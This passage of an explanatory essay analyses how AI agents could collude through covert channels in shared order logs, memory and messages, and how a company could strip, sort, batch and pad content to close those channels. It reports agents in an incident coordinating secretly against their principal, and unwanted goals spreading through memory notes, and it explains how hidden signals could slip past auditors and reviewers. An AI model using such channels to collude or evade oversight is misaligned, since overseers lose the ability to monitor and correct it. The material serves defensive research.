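Every message that the principal removes makes colluders with identical aims less precise, and each bit it removes, which halves the number of messages, multiplies their mean squared error by four. But they can lose many messages and still coordinate closely. Halving the 1,440 forms of a log entry raises the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 0.0002 to 0.0004, or from about 17 to 35 seconds if θ is a time of day. Agents that face a yes-or-no question, as in the scheme with the first quotes, lose nothing as long as two messages remain.

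The bias b measures how far the two agents' interests are from each other, not how far they are from the company's. In the theory, talk between parties with directly opposed interests conveys nothing useful, but this applies only to the sender and receiver of a message. The agents' conflict with the company would make their messages to it unreliable and leave their messages to each other unaffected. A company that overlooks this might wrongly conclude that agents working against it cannot benefit from cheap talk.

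A third party that understands the messages can change what a sender reveals. Wolitzky notes that a sender may tell the truth in private to a receiver with the same aims, but say nothing informative if a second receiver with very different aims is listening. A covert code gives agents this privacy even in a log that the company can read. If the company learned the code, the agents would have to consider how it would react. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) models talk in front of witnesses, and in one of its cases the presence of a witness raises the bias from δ to δ + δ². At δ = 0.08, this small increase reduces the number of intervals from three to two.

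The company could also try to make the agents' aims differ, for instance by rewarding each for beating the other's prices. A small difference would not be enough to stop them communicating, because in this model they can still use two distinct messages even with a bias of 0.2.

### Why noise sometimes helps

Random errors always reduce a channel's capacity, but they can make a strategic sender willing to reveal more. The game theorist Roger Myerson illustrated this with a carrier pigeon example, which *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) summarises. States A and B are equally likely. The sender knows which is true, and the receiver chooses X, Y or Z. The table gives the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

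| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, the sender will not report the state honestly. A receiver who knew the state was B would choose Z, which gives the sender 0, so the sender would claim A and get 1. The receiver therefore ignores the message and chooses Y. Suppose instead that the sender uses a pigeon that gets lost half the time, and sends it only in state A. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If it does not arrive, the state may still be A, and Y remains a best choice. In state B, the sender now prefers to send nothing, because it gets 2 from Y and only 1 from X. The sender's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

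Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found the same effect in Crawford and Sobel's model, using a channel that sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one. With a bias of b = 0.1 and no noise, the sender can separate at most two intervals, which leaves a mean squared error of 37/1,200. If one message in 126 is random, three intervals become possible and the error falls to 36/1,200. The receiver, unsure whether a message is genuine, moves its action towards the average. For low states this raises the action, as the sender wants, so the sender has less reason to exaggerate. The gain is small because random messages also mislead the receiver. But at biases between 1/4 and 1/2, noise allows some communication where there would otherwise be none.

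The advantage of noise disappears when agents have identical aims, a case Blume and colleagues leave out. The sender is already honest, so noise can't improve its incentives and only destroys information. (If randomness did help such a pair, they could add it themselves.) Adding noise is therefore a reasonable measure against agents that want the same thing, but it could backfire slightly against agents whose aims differ.

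### When agents believe an announcement

Collusion usually depends on what each side intends to do, and intentions are harder to trust than reports of fact. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) discusses two tests of whether to believe an announcement, both from the game theorist Robert Aumann. An announcement is *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the other side believed it. It is *self-signalling* if only a sender who plans to carry it out would want the other side to believe it.

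A pricing game from their experiment shows the difference. Two players each choose a Low, Medium or High price. They get 120 each if both choose High and 90 each if both choose Medium. If one chooses High and the other Medium, the High player gets 4 and the Medium player gets 96. Announcing High is self-committing, because a player does best by choosing High if the partner believes the announcement. But it is not self-signalling, because a player who secretly plans to choose Medium also wants the partner to choose High, which raises the player's own payoff from 90 to 96. By Aumann's stricter test, the announcement therefore gives the partner no information about the player's plan.

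The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought this test was too strict. They pointed out that it leads to implausible predictions in games of this kind and that no announcement in a collusion game could pass it. Cooper and Kühn require only that announcements be self-committing and that the two players' proposals be compatible.

The purchasing agents could face the problem that worried Aumann. If the company ranks them against each other, an agent that has searched fully may still want the other to think it took the first quote, so that the other stops searching and pays more. The other agent would then have reason to distrust the code.

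### Experiments with people

Cooper and Kühn had 346 students play this pricing game as the second stage of a longer one. In the first stage, two players who both chose High got 60 each. If one cheated on an agreement to choose High by playing Medium, the cheat got 114, a gain of 54, and the other lost 24. The victim could retaliate in the second stage. If both then played Medium, the cheat got 90 instead of 120, and that loss of 30 was too small to deter cheating. If both played Low, the cheat got only 30, a loss of 90. A threat therefore had to specify Low to make an agreement hold.

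Everyone played 20 rounds, each with a new partner. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by round 10 only 4 per cent chose High in the first stage. From round 11, the groups had different ways to communicate.

| Messages allowed from round 11 | Pairs that reached an agreement | Choice of High in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Stayed rare |
| Menu of first-stage prices | 51% | Rose, then almost disappeared |
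| Menu that also allowed conditional second-stage prices | 55% | Rose, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first stage | 98% | Fell at first, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before both stages | 100% | Stayed high throughout |

The simpler menu offered four answers for each player's price, or 16 combinations, so it carried four bits. Players could use it to propose that both choose High, but not to threaten retaliation. The longer menu allowed an effective threat, and 24 per cent of pairs using it made explicit threats, against 18 per cent of pairs in free chat before the first stage. But 90 per cent of the menu users' threats specified Medium, which was too mild to work. In that chat group, every explicit threat specified Low, and receiving one reduced the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points.

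The longer menu therefore had enough capacity, but people used it badly. A principal who only counts bits would have expected it to allow about as much collusion as chat. Cooper and Kühn also ruled out the explanation that menu users had only one turn. In a follow-up with several turns, more pairs reached agreements but collusion was no more common.

Collusion remained stable in the group that could chat before both stages, which contradicted the theory. A chance to talk after cheating should weaken threats, because by then both players gain by forgiving and choosing High. Many pairs did forgive, but 73 per cent of the players who had kept an agreement that their partner broke also told the partner off, often crudely. Cooper and Kühn suggest that most players kept their agreements to avoid a scolding.

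Other experiments also suggest that the kind of message matters. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that exchanging hard (verifiable) information raised prices only slightly, while exchanging soft (unverifiable) information raised them substantially. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compared non-binding price announcements with unrestricted written messages, and the announcements helped firms coordinate on a high price only under some conditions.

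In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) measured how much groups of different sizes gain from free chat. The 168 students acted as firms that set prices from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price won the whole market. In the main groups, the firms first played without communication and then with a minute of chat before each decision.

| Firms in the market | Average selling price without chat | With chat |
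|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets. Groups of four gained most from chat, and pairs gained least because they already colluded fairly well without it. If agents follow the same pattern, removing a channel will reduce collusion less between two agents than among four.

Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for six markets of four firms, letting them chat first and then making them play in silence. Their average price in the silent phase was 67.0, compared with 6.0 for firms that had never chatted. With so few markets, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Practice alone does not explain the higher price, since firms that stayed silent in both phases averaged only 5.7 in the second. Prices did drift down during the silent phase, so the effect of chat faded.

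### From people to AI agents

The incentives in these games do not depend on who is playing, so agents that can gain by cheating each other will also need a credible way to deter it. A narrow channel makes a conditional threat harder to express. But it would be unwise to count on agents using a menu as badly as the students did. A capable model can calculate from the payoffs that a threat of Medium will not work, and agents may play thousands of rounds, while the students played ten with messages. Scolding, however, may have less effect on agents than on people.

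AI agents may also be quicker than people to trust each other. The small language models in Zeng and Rudzicz's card game challenged their partners far less once they could exchange private promises, but receiving a promise had no significant effect on cheating among Cooper and Kühn's students. The games differ too much to compare directly, but the models did not appear to need threats. Some of the agents in the OpenAI incident put their own tasks at risk to collect information for others, which suggests that their aims were nearly identical. If so, conflicts of interest would do little to limit what such agents tell each other.

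The results from the reversed markets suggest closing a channel before agents have used it. Unlike antitrust authorities, a company can also replace its agents with fresh copies that have no memory of earlier exchanges. This removes the agents' shared code only if it was stored in their memory or files. Training can also give the model itself a habit of looking for such channels, which every fresh copy would inherit.

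## Removing content the principal does not need

Colluding agents can use any detail they are free to vary, but the principal needs some details far more than others. Stripping removes those it needs least. To choose what to strip from the order log, the company needs to know how much it would lose without each detail and how many bits colluders could send through it. It then starts with the detail that has the smallest loss per bit.

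### What a field is worth

In decision theory, the loss from removing content is the *value of information*, which is how much better the principal can expect to do when it decides with the information than without it. A field that never changes a decision has no value in this sense, even if people like to see it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 orders in 100 are for parts a plant needs urgently. A special delivery costs $1, and an urgent part that comes by ordinary delivery costs the plant $9 in lost production. With priority codes, the warehouse makes five special deliveries per 100 orders, at an average cost of 5 cents an order. Without the codes, it cannot tell which orders are urgent, so it would send everything by ordinary delivery, at an average cost of 45 cents an order, because special delivery for everything would cost $1 an order. The codes therefore save the company 40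 cents an order.

The comment is worth much less, 1 cent an order, because it saves the warehouse a $10 phone call once in every 1,000 orders. The sequence of the tags and the exact minute of posting don't affect any decision.

| Detail | Bits | Loss per entry if removed | Loss per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting minute | 3.91 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Order of 3 tags | 2.58 | Nothing | Nothing |
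| Comment | 3.00 | 1 cent | 0.33 cents |
| Priority code | 1.00 | 40 cents | 40 cents |

The posting minute and the tag order come first, but the company cannot delete them, because every entry has to appear at some time and its tags have to be in some order. Deleting the stored time would not help against an agent that watches entries arrive. Instead, the company needs software that sorts the tags and posts entries in batches. The comment is the first detail the company can delete outright. Deleting it cuts the acceptable versions of an entry from 1,440 to 180, and the bound from 10.5 bits per entry to 7.5. At 20 entries a day, this takes 60 bits a day from colluders and costs the company 20 cents. Removing the priority code as well would take only another 20 bits a day from them and cost the company $8.

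Dropping the comment does not stop the scheme with the first quotes, but it limits what else the agents can arrange.

The company should revise its estimates after each removal, because fields can overlap. If the comment and a tag both identify fragile parts, the company can remove either one, but the warehouse then needs the other.

The company also has to decide how much content to remove. It can set the number of bits it will tolerate and accept the resulting loss of usefulness, or set the loss it will accept and remove as many bits as that allows. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes privacy methods that start from the required usefulness and then disclose as little as possible, which suits information that important decisions depend on. In Tailor's formal version of this trade-off, any required level of usefulness has a minimum amount of leakage, and no set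 of rules can go below that minimum while keeping the system that useful.

### Ways to remove content

An *allow-list* names the fields that a message may contain and, where possible, their permitted values. Software rejects everything else. A list of forbidden fields is weaker because it allows any field its designer did not think of. In Tailor's tests, checks on the structure of messages made hidden information harder to recover, but the benefit levelled off because agents could still choose between acceptable plans.

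Prose is the hardest content to put on a list, so some designs replace it with typed values. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let one agent pass another only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. In their shopping example, an agent reads each product review and passes on two whole numbers, one of which is a 0-to-10 rating of how strongly the review supports the product. If the other number uses the same scale, the pair has 121 possible values and can carry at most about 6.9 bits, however long the review is.

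Jacob and colleagues designed this method to stop prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions that hijack an agent. The attacks failed in all three of their test systems. Preventing collusion requires tighter limits, because agents with a shared code can use a number as a message even though it cannot hold an instruction. An ordinary 64-bit integer has room for eight characters of text, so each number needs a narrow range as well as a type.

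A principal that needs a figure may not need every digit. Dropping the last digit from Lampson's bill would cut the number of acceptable amounts from a hundred to ten, and the information it can carry from 6.6 bits to 3.3. Delaying information can make it useless for coordination without removing any of it. If the purchasing agents could see each other's entries only the next day, neither would learn in time that the other had stopped searching. They could still use the log to agree on a pattern for the next week.

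A principal can also give each agent or task its own store. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, using groups of four agents, two of which each held half of a calculation. In one run, one agent could work out the number 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. The instructions described the store as a place for the agent's own intermediate work and never mentioned other agents.

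With a shared store, both GPT-6 Astra agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. They never did when each had a private store, which looked the same to them as the shared one. The agents saved their results just as often when no other agent could read them, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves rather than signalling.

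Models differed mainly in how often they wrote anything down. Claude Sonnet 5 seldom did, so its agents seldom found a partner's result. But when the researchers placed the missing number in the store beforehand, both agents gave the right answer in 98 of 100 runs. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to write little is not a safeguard, and that principals should separate shared stores and log their use. Separation made this task impossible, however, because the agents needed each other's numbers. Separate stores suit agents whose jobs are independent, and they also prevent agents from accidentally overwriting each other's data. In some runs, agents happened to choose the same generic name for a stored value and read back a number that another agent had written over their own.

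Finally, the company should check whether the purchasing agents need to read the order log. If neither has any use for the other's entries, removing their read access loses nothing and closes the log as a direct channel between them, however many bits each entry contains. But they may need the log, for example to combine orders for a bulk discount. They would then need the part, the quantity and the priority code, which shows whether an order is too urgent to wait for another. They would not need the comment, so the company can hide it from them and leave it visible to the warehouse, which saves even the 1 cent. Because a field's value depends on who reads it, the calculation works best when done separately for each reader.

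### Choosing what each recipient receives

Setting rules by hand for every reader becomes laborious when agents exchange many kinds of message. Two systems from privacy research automate the choice.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, call their approach Minimum-Necessary Communication. In their example, an agent knows when a user is free and why the user is busy at other times, but a coordinating agent needs only a meeting time. The application first sets a contract for the message that states its purpose and recipient, the fields it may contain, how long it remains valid, where the recipient may forward it, and whether anyone may store it in memory.

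The application then generates several versions of the message, such as a full explanation, a summary without the sensitive words, and the chosen time alone. It discards any version that breaks the contract or leaves out something the recipient needs. It then sends the remaining version with the lowest estimated risk of revealing private information. A monitor continues to enforce the contract after delivery, so the recipient cannot forward or store the message unless the contract allows it.

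A stricter variant tracks how much earlier messages may have revealed and keeps the total within a budget. In another variant, if no version of a message is safe, a trusted program does the private calculation and returns only the permitted result.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios with each of three small language models. Five attackers then tried to infer the private facts, first from the final output alone and then from the internal messages, logs and memory as well. The last column shows how much the internal material improved the most successful attacker's accuracy.

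| Policy | Tasks completed | Gain in attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sharing | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Rewriting messages to remove private content | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| With a budget for total disclosure | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| With a budget and delegation | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

The basic system reduced leakage by about 90% and also raised task success. Task success may have risen because shorter messages gave these small models less to misread. If so, stronger models may gain less. The stricter variants reduced leakage slightly further but completed far fewer tasks.

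The contract made the greatest difference after delivery. When the researchers kept the message text the same and tried forbidden forwarding, logging and storage, rewriting alone let through 99.9 per cent of the attempts, compared with 0.4 per cent under the contract. This may be the most useful part of the design for a principal worried about signals, because it limits how many agents can read a message and for how long.

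Ogundoyin and Ikram instead apply a filter, RECONS, to messages that agents have already written. It first looks for sensitive values, using fixed patterns for items such as account numbers and a language model for facts expressed in prose. It then checks whether the policy allows the recipient to see each value. If not, it encrypts the value, substitutes a pseudonym, rewrites the passage or deletes it.

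In 405 scenarios, the RECONS filter cut the share of prohibited values that stayed readable from 96.7 per cent to 29.3 per cent. Deleting every detected value, regardless of recipient, left 28.3 per cent readable. However, RECONS preserved 94.1 per cent of permitted disclosures, while blanket deletion preserved 20.5 per cent, although these two figures come from only 303 instances in 10 scenarios. Ogundoyin and Ikram did not directly measure whether the agents completed their tasks.

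Much of the benefit came from simple rules. When Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced the check on each recipient with a fixed allow-list of fields, the share of prohibited values that stayed readable rose only to 29.8 per cent. Of the remaining leakage, 95.5 per cent was values that the filter had failed to detect.

Both teams tested their systems mainly on the disclosure of sensitive facts, not on agents that signal on purpose, and Ogundoyin and Ikram explicitly exclude collusion from their main tests. An agent can signal without disclosing anything sensitive. If eight meeting times would suit everyone, the agent's choice among them can carry three bits even though the message contains only the time. A filter that searches for sensitive values is not designed to flag a priority code. Replacing values can also preserve a signal, because RECONS always gives the same name the same pseudonym, so a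 receiver can still tell which of several names the sender chose. The measured reductions in leakage are therefore weak evidence of how many bits colluders would lose.

### When the principal or its overseers need the content

Some fields, such as the priority code, are equally useful to the principal and to colluding agents. The company cannot merge the two codes, because they mean different things for parts that are not routine. It could have software set the code from stock levels, in line with Lampson's principle of masking, but only if the software can assess urgency as accurately as the agent.

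Xu and colleagues encountered a similar problem in 400 cases where the recipient needed evidence derived from private information. Unrestricted sharing completed 86.5 per cent of these tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4 per cent. Their basic system cut exposure to 4.2 per cent but lowered task success to 68.4 per cent. Adding a budget and a trusted program to do the private calculation raised success to 80.4 per cent and cut exposure to 1.6 per cent. The system needed that program in about two fifths of cases, so this remedy depends on having a component that the principal trusts more than its agents.

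An average can also hide value that appears only rarely. Suppose one comment in 5,000 settles a dispute with a supplier and saves the company $200. That adds an average of 4 cents to the value of each comment, but at 20 entries a day a saving like this would occur about once in 250 days, so a trial lasting a few weeks would probably miss it. To preserve this value while restricting the channel, the company can store full copies of all entries somewhere the agents cannot read them, and show the agents only the shortened versions. If the company uses an AI auditor to examine the full copies, it also has to control what the auditor writes, because the auditor could otherwise pass the signal back to the purchasing agents without recognising it.

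Overseers may need the content that has the most room for hidden messages. For example, an agent could hide a message in a free-text comment explaining why it accepted the first quote, but a reviewer may need that comment to check the agent's reasoning. Keeping a full copy for reviewers solves this problem as long as the agents still have to write the explanation.

Stripping content does not help if it pushes agents towards signals that people cannot read. An overseer could have read the agents' messages in the package store, but would have learned very little from a complete record of priority codes. A principal that discovers a readable channel may therefore want to study the messages before closing it, provided the agents cannot do serious harm in the meantime.

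### Notes that outlast a session

Memory is especially hard to strip because it exists to carry information whose use the principal cannot fully predict. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that neither auditing memory nor disabling it is enough. They gave an agent a goal that its principal would not want, such as deleting the only copy of a team's documentation, in a session where it could not carry the goal out. A second agent without that goal then worked on an unrelated task in a session where the action was possible. The goal spread if the first agent recorded it and the second acted on it.

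The researchers compared defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario. With no defence, the goal spread in 71 per cent of runs. Having a language model audit each note before storage cut this to 34 per cent. Removing the memory tool cut it to 11 per cent, with agents leaving the goal in ordinary files instead. In control runs, where the first agent had no unwanted goal, the second never took the harmful action.

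The auditor was better at stopping plainly harmful goals than goals that were wrong only in context. Across the wider set of tests, it reduced the spread of plainly harmful goals from 48 to 14 per cent, and of goals wrong only in context from 68 to 40 per cent. It read each note without seeing the situation in which a later agent would use it, so it often had no basis for telling a bad working rule from a good one. A coded signal would be even harder to catch, because the note could be true, useful and harmless except when read by an agent that knows the code.

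Removing memory prevented about 85 per cent of the successes seen without a defence, but it did not stop them all. The first agents still recorded their goals in roughly as many scenarios as before. The main obstacle was that the second agent now had to find and open the right file, whereas the system had loaded memory automatically. Two agents that already knew where to look would not have this difficulty, so the 11 per cent may understate what deliberate colluders could achieve. But the researchers let files persist between sessions, so the experiment does not show what would happen if each task also had its own files.

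Das and colleagues consider a general ban on persistent storage impractical because useful agents depend on it. Expiry dates are a less drastic option. In five of eight tests where later sessions added many notes to memory, the unwanted goal was about as effective after 100 unrelated sessions as before them. A contract like those in Minimum-Necessary Communication could have deleted the note containing the goal long before then, but it would also delete lessons an agent might need later.

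The researchers created the goals through instructions and searched for wording that produced the behaviour, so the percentages do not show how often agents would pass on unwanted goals of their own accord. The goal spread in 58 per cent of runs when the instructions stated it explicitly, and in 18 per cent when they described only what the first agent valued.

Das and colleagues recommend checking inherited information at the point where an agent acts on it. Before an agent deletes a file, for example, the system would check whether its current task justifies the deletion, regardless of any recommendation in an earlier note. The company could likewise require evidence of other quotes before either of its purchasing agents accepts a price. An agent that had received a signal to stop searching would then still have to search. This protects the company even against signals it never detects,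 but only for decisions where it knows what a good justification looks like.

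## Fixing the form and timing of what remains

After the company deletes the comment, most of the 7.5 bits left in each entry of the order log are in the sequence of the tags and the minute of posting. The company can let a *gateway*, a program that every entry must pass through on its way to the log, set both instead of the agents. The gateway is an active warden whose fixed rules permit only one form for each content.

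### Sorting, batching and padding

The gateway puts the three tags in alphabetical order, so six possible sequences become one. It then holds each entry until the next scheduled release, which happens every 15 minutes.

| State of the log | Acceptable versions of an entry | Bits per entry | Bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four free choices | 1,440 | 10.49 | 210 |
| Comment deleted | 180 | 7.49 | 150 |
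| Tags sorted | 30 | 4.91 | 98 |
| Entries released on schedule | 2 | 1.00 | 20 |

The gateway has removed 6.5 bits per entry that the warehouse doesn't use, leaving only the priority code. One bit is still enough for the scheme with the first quotes.

The last step in the table works only if the agent cannot choose which release its entry goes into. Suppose an order arrives at 10:07 and the agent has 15 minutes to post the entry. If the gateway releases whatever it holds at 10:15 and again at 10:30, the agent can choose between the two releases by posting early or late, which restores one bit. The gateway should instead hold each entry until 15 minutes after the order arrived, then include it in the next release. The entry then appears at 10:30 whenever the agent posts it. The gateway also has to sort the entries within each release, for example by an order number that the agent does not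 choose. If the agent could choose the order of three entries, they would carry 2.58 bits, as much as the three tags did.

Each value also needs a single written form. If the log accepts a quantity as 12, 12.0 or 012, the agent can send 1.58 bits by choosing among them. The same applies to date formats and to suppliers with more than one accepted name.

The usual remedy for length is *padding*, which adds meaningless filler until every message has a standard size. The gateway in Zhao and colleagues' design pads outgoing messages and controls their pace. The core of the system allocates processor time in fixed slices, which makes it harder for programs to signal through the load on the machine. If a message can have any length from 1 to 1,024 bytes, its size can carry 10 bits. Padding it to the next multiple of 256 leaves four sizes, or two bits. But padding only works against an observer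 who can see a message's size but not its content. An agent that reads the log can tell where the text stops and the filler begins, so in that case the company has to limit the permitted values instead.

Ties between suppliers are harder, because the choice has consequences outside the log. Always choosing the first supplier alphabetically would give one supplier every tied order. A random draw is fairer, as long as the agent doesn't make it, since it could keep drawing until it got the supplier it wanted. To prevent this, the gateway settles the tie with *public randomness*, a number that an outside service publishes after the agent has submitted its entry. Anyone can repeat the calculation later. The gateway must also work out from the quotes which suppliers have tied, because an agent that wrote the list could signal by leaving a supplier off.

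### How much change users will tolerate

Network researchers built similar gateways for internet traffic more than twenty years ago. Each packet of data has a header, whose fields tell computers how to handle it, and some of those fields have room for a hidden message. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) wrote software that hid messages in these fields, then built a gateway, called an active warden, that closed off the space.

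Fisk and colleagues introduced *minimal requisite fidelity* to set how far the warden degrades each message. It is a level of accuracy that users still find acceptable but that hidden messages do not survive. For an image, human perception sets the limit, and the warden can add noise that viewers do not notice. Noise in a packet header could break the connection, because computers interpret every field strictly. But the protocol's specification states what each field means, so the warden can tell which differences matter and remove the rest. Fisk and colleagues concluded that this gives high assurance of completely eliminating certain covert channels, which adding noise to an image cannot offer.

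The order log is more like a packet header than an image. The warehouse needs to know which tags an entry has, and the company can specify that the sequence of the tags has no meaning. The posting time only has to be accurate enough for the warehouse to plan deliveries.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team was developing such wardens, gave a practical reason for altering all traffic instead of waiting for a detector's alarm: the damage may already have happened by the time anyone reacts. OpenAI's experience with its package store fits this, since staff noticed the first message board weeks before anyone acted against it.

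The rules can be very simple. *TCP Normalizations* lists those that one program applied to TCP, a basic protocol for internet connections. The program clears the bits that TCP reserves for future use. If the operator asks, it also clears two flags that report network congestion. These flags occupy bits that TCP's designers had once reserved, so a warden with an outdated specification would disable a useful feature. The company could make the same mistake if warehouse staff began to treat the first tag as the most important. It would do better to add a field that names the main tag. With three tags, that field can carry 1.58 bits, compared with 2.58 if the tags can appear in any order.

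Colluders may also adapt to the rules. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels that adjust automatically to get past filters. A warden with fixed rules is ineffective against them, according to *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021). Some wardens therefore change their active rules from time to time, and the second paper proposes choosing them based on the traffic. Rotation makes sense on a busy network, where applying every rule to every packet may take too long, but the company's gateway handles only 20 entries a day and can apply every rule to each one. Agents that adapt then have to find a detail that no rule covers, so a fixed form works best with an allow-list of fields.

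### Replacing the sender's random numbers

Some messages cannot have a single fixed form because they must contain a random number. Many encryption methods, for example, need one so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results. A sender that picks the number can hide information in it, and nobody can object to the choice because every value is acceptable.

In *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) asked how a user could be secure if someone had tampered with her computer. They proposed a second machine, a *reverse firewall*, that sits between the computer and the outside world and modifies messages in either direction, adding randomness of its own.

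Suppose, for example, that every log entry had to contain a random number from 000 to 999. An agent that chose the number could use it to send almost 10 bits. If the gateway then adds its own random number from the same range and keeps the last three digits of the sum, every result is equally likely whatever the agent chose. A reader who does not know the gateway's number therefore learns nothing about the agent's choice.

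The same method works inside encryption. In a scheme called ElGamal, the sender encrypts a message m by choosing a random number r and sending the pair

gʳ, m·hʳ

where g and h are public. A reverse firewall picks another random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ. The pair becomes gʳ⁺ˢ and m·hʳ⁺ˢ, which the recipient decrypts in the usual way to get m. The firewall never learns m, and the sum r + s reveals nothing about r.

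Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz required a reverse firewall to keep the protocol working, preserve its security even if the user's computer misbehaves, and prevent the computer from leaking information through the firewall. Under their strict definition of the last requirement, an adversary should not even be able to tell whether the computer has been tampered with. For the purchasing agents, this would mean that one agent could not learn from the log whether the other was willing to collude.

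They also proved that some channels cannot meet this standard. In a commitment scheme, the sender fixes a message that the receiver cannot yet read and reveals it later. No reverse firewall can stop the sender from leaking information to the receiver, because the scheme exists to deliver a message the sender has chosen. The priority code has the same problem as long as one agent decides how urgent an order is and the other can read that decision.

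Two other features of Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's constructions carry over to agents. A tampered computer may behave normally until it receives one particular message, so one protocol protects the user partly by re-randomising what she receives. A gateway should likewise standardise what agents read from outside as well as what they write. The formal model leaves out timing, but Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz advise that real firewalls should control it, for instance by fixing the time between an incoming message and the response. The release at 10:30 follows the same rule, because the delay is measured from the order rather than from the agent's entry.

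### The hiding game

A comment in ordinary prose has no specification that lists which differences matter, and no random number to replace. The warden can still alter it, but too much alteration makes it less useful to the principal. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) models this situation as a game. The hider changes some ordinary material to embed a message, and the attacker, who corresponds to the warden, changes it again to destroy the message. Each may introduce only a limited amount of distortion. The value of the game, called the *hiding capacity*, is the highest rate at which the hider can send information reliably when both play optimally.

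The simplest case is a long string of zeros and ones, all equally likely. Let D₁ be the share of digits the hider may change, D₂ the share the warden may change, and h(D) the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability D. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, cover this case. Over a middle range of values, the capacity per digit is

C = h(D₁) − h(D₂).

If the hider may change 30 per cent of the digits, the capacity falls as follows.

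| Share of digits the warden may change | Capacity per 100 digits |
|---|---|
| None | 88 bits |
| 5% | 59 bits |
| 10% | 41 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

(The last row lies outside the middle range, but a warden allowed to change half the digits can make the whole string random, so colluders can read nothing from it.) Changing one digit in ten removes about half the capacity, and colluders with a good enough code can still use the rest.

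The game also explains why sorting tags works so well. Their order makes no difference to the warehouse, so the warden can change effectively 100 per cent of it. The gateway can harmlessly vary any detail that an agent can, provided the gateway can identify which versions are equivalent. It can do this exactly for tags but only approximately for prose, where each mistake loses some meaning for the principal.

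Wang and Moulin added the condition that the altered material have exactly the same statistics as the original, so that no test can detect the message. For random digits, this condition does not reduce the capacity. A warden who only looks for unusual patterns therefore does not limit how much hiders can send if they share a secret key and use the best possible code. Moulin and O'Sullivan found that many systems in use at the time performed far below capacity, so real colluders may also fall short of it.

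*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) extends the game by letting one meaning have several equivalent expressions. The hider chooses the meaning, but a fixed random mechanism chooses the expression, much like a gateway that takes the choice of wording away from an agent. If eight sentences express only two different meanings, the agent's choice falls from three bits to one. Huo and Xiang prove that such grouping cannot raise the capacity above that of the original game in a like-for-like comparison with no added tolerance for changes in meaning.

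The original theory also assumes very long messages and a receiver who knows how the attacker operates. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (Liu and Li, 2026) drops both assumptions. The hider sends a single message and knows only that the attack is one of a set of possible attacks. The hider can still choose a code that works against every attack in the set, but the guaranteed performance falls as the set grows. Keeping the gateway's methods secret can therefore make signalling somewhat harder, but a company should not rely on secrecy alone.

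### Admitting only messages in a fixed form

Tailor applies fixed forms to the messages of language-model agents. Each agent submits an envelope containing the message and its metadata, tool calls, timing and any actions. A small program, the verifier, converts the envelope to a standard form and runs six checks. If any check fails, the verifier records the reason and rejects the envelope, so the message never reaches the other agents.

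- The *policy* check confirms that the agent is using the current version of the rules.
- The *seed* check confirms that it used the public random numbers assigned to this turn, so it could not draw again until it liked the result.
- The *chain* check compares a digital fingerprint of the conversation so far, which would change if someone had altered an earlier message.
- The *latent* check confirms that the content fits a limited structure. A fixed rule then turns the content into text, so the agent has no choice of words.
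- The *canonical* check covers the order of fields, the precision of numbers and the layout of tool calls.
- The *proof* check requires evidence, from cryptography or secure hardware, that the agent's software really followed these steps. Without it, the verifier would have to take the software's word.

The design supports an upper limit on what a conversation can reveal about a hidden fact, such as whether an agent made a full search. An accepted envelope depends on permitted information, public random numbers, the structured content, and whatever the checks fail to control. Colluders gain nothing from the first two, because everyone can account for them. The envelope therefore can't reveal more than the content and the uncontrolled remainder do together. Adding up the turns gives

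total leakage ≤ leakage through content + declared leftovers.

The leftovers are allowances the designer states in advance for timing, tools, the way software breaks text into pieces, and actions in the outside world. In the order log, the content of each entry can carry one bit through the priority code. If the company also allowed 0.2 bits per entry for irregular release times, the limit would be 1.2 bits per entry, or 24 bits a day. The limit holds only if the allowances are large enough, so a designer who overlooks a channel will calculate a limit that is too low.

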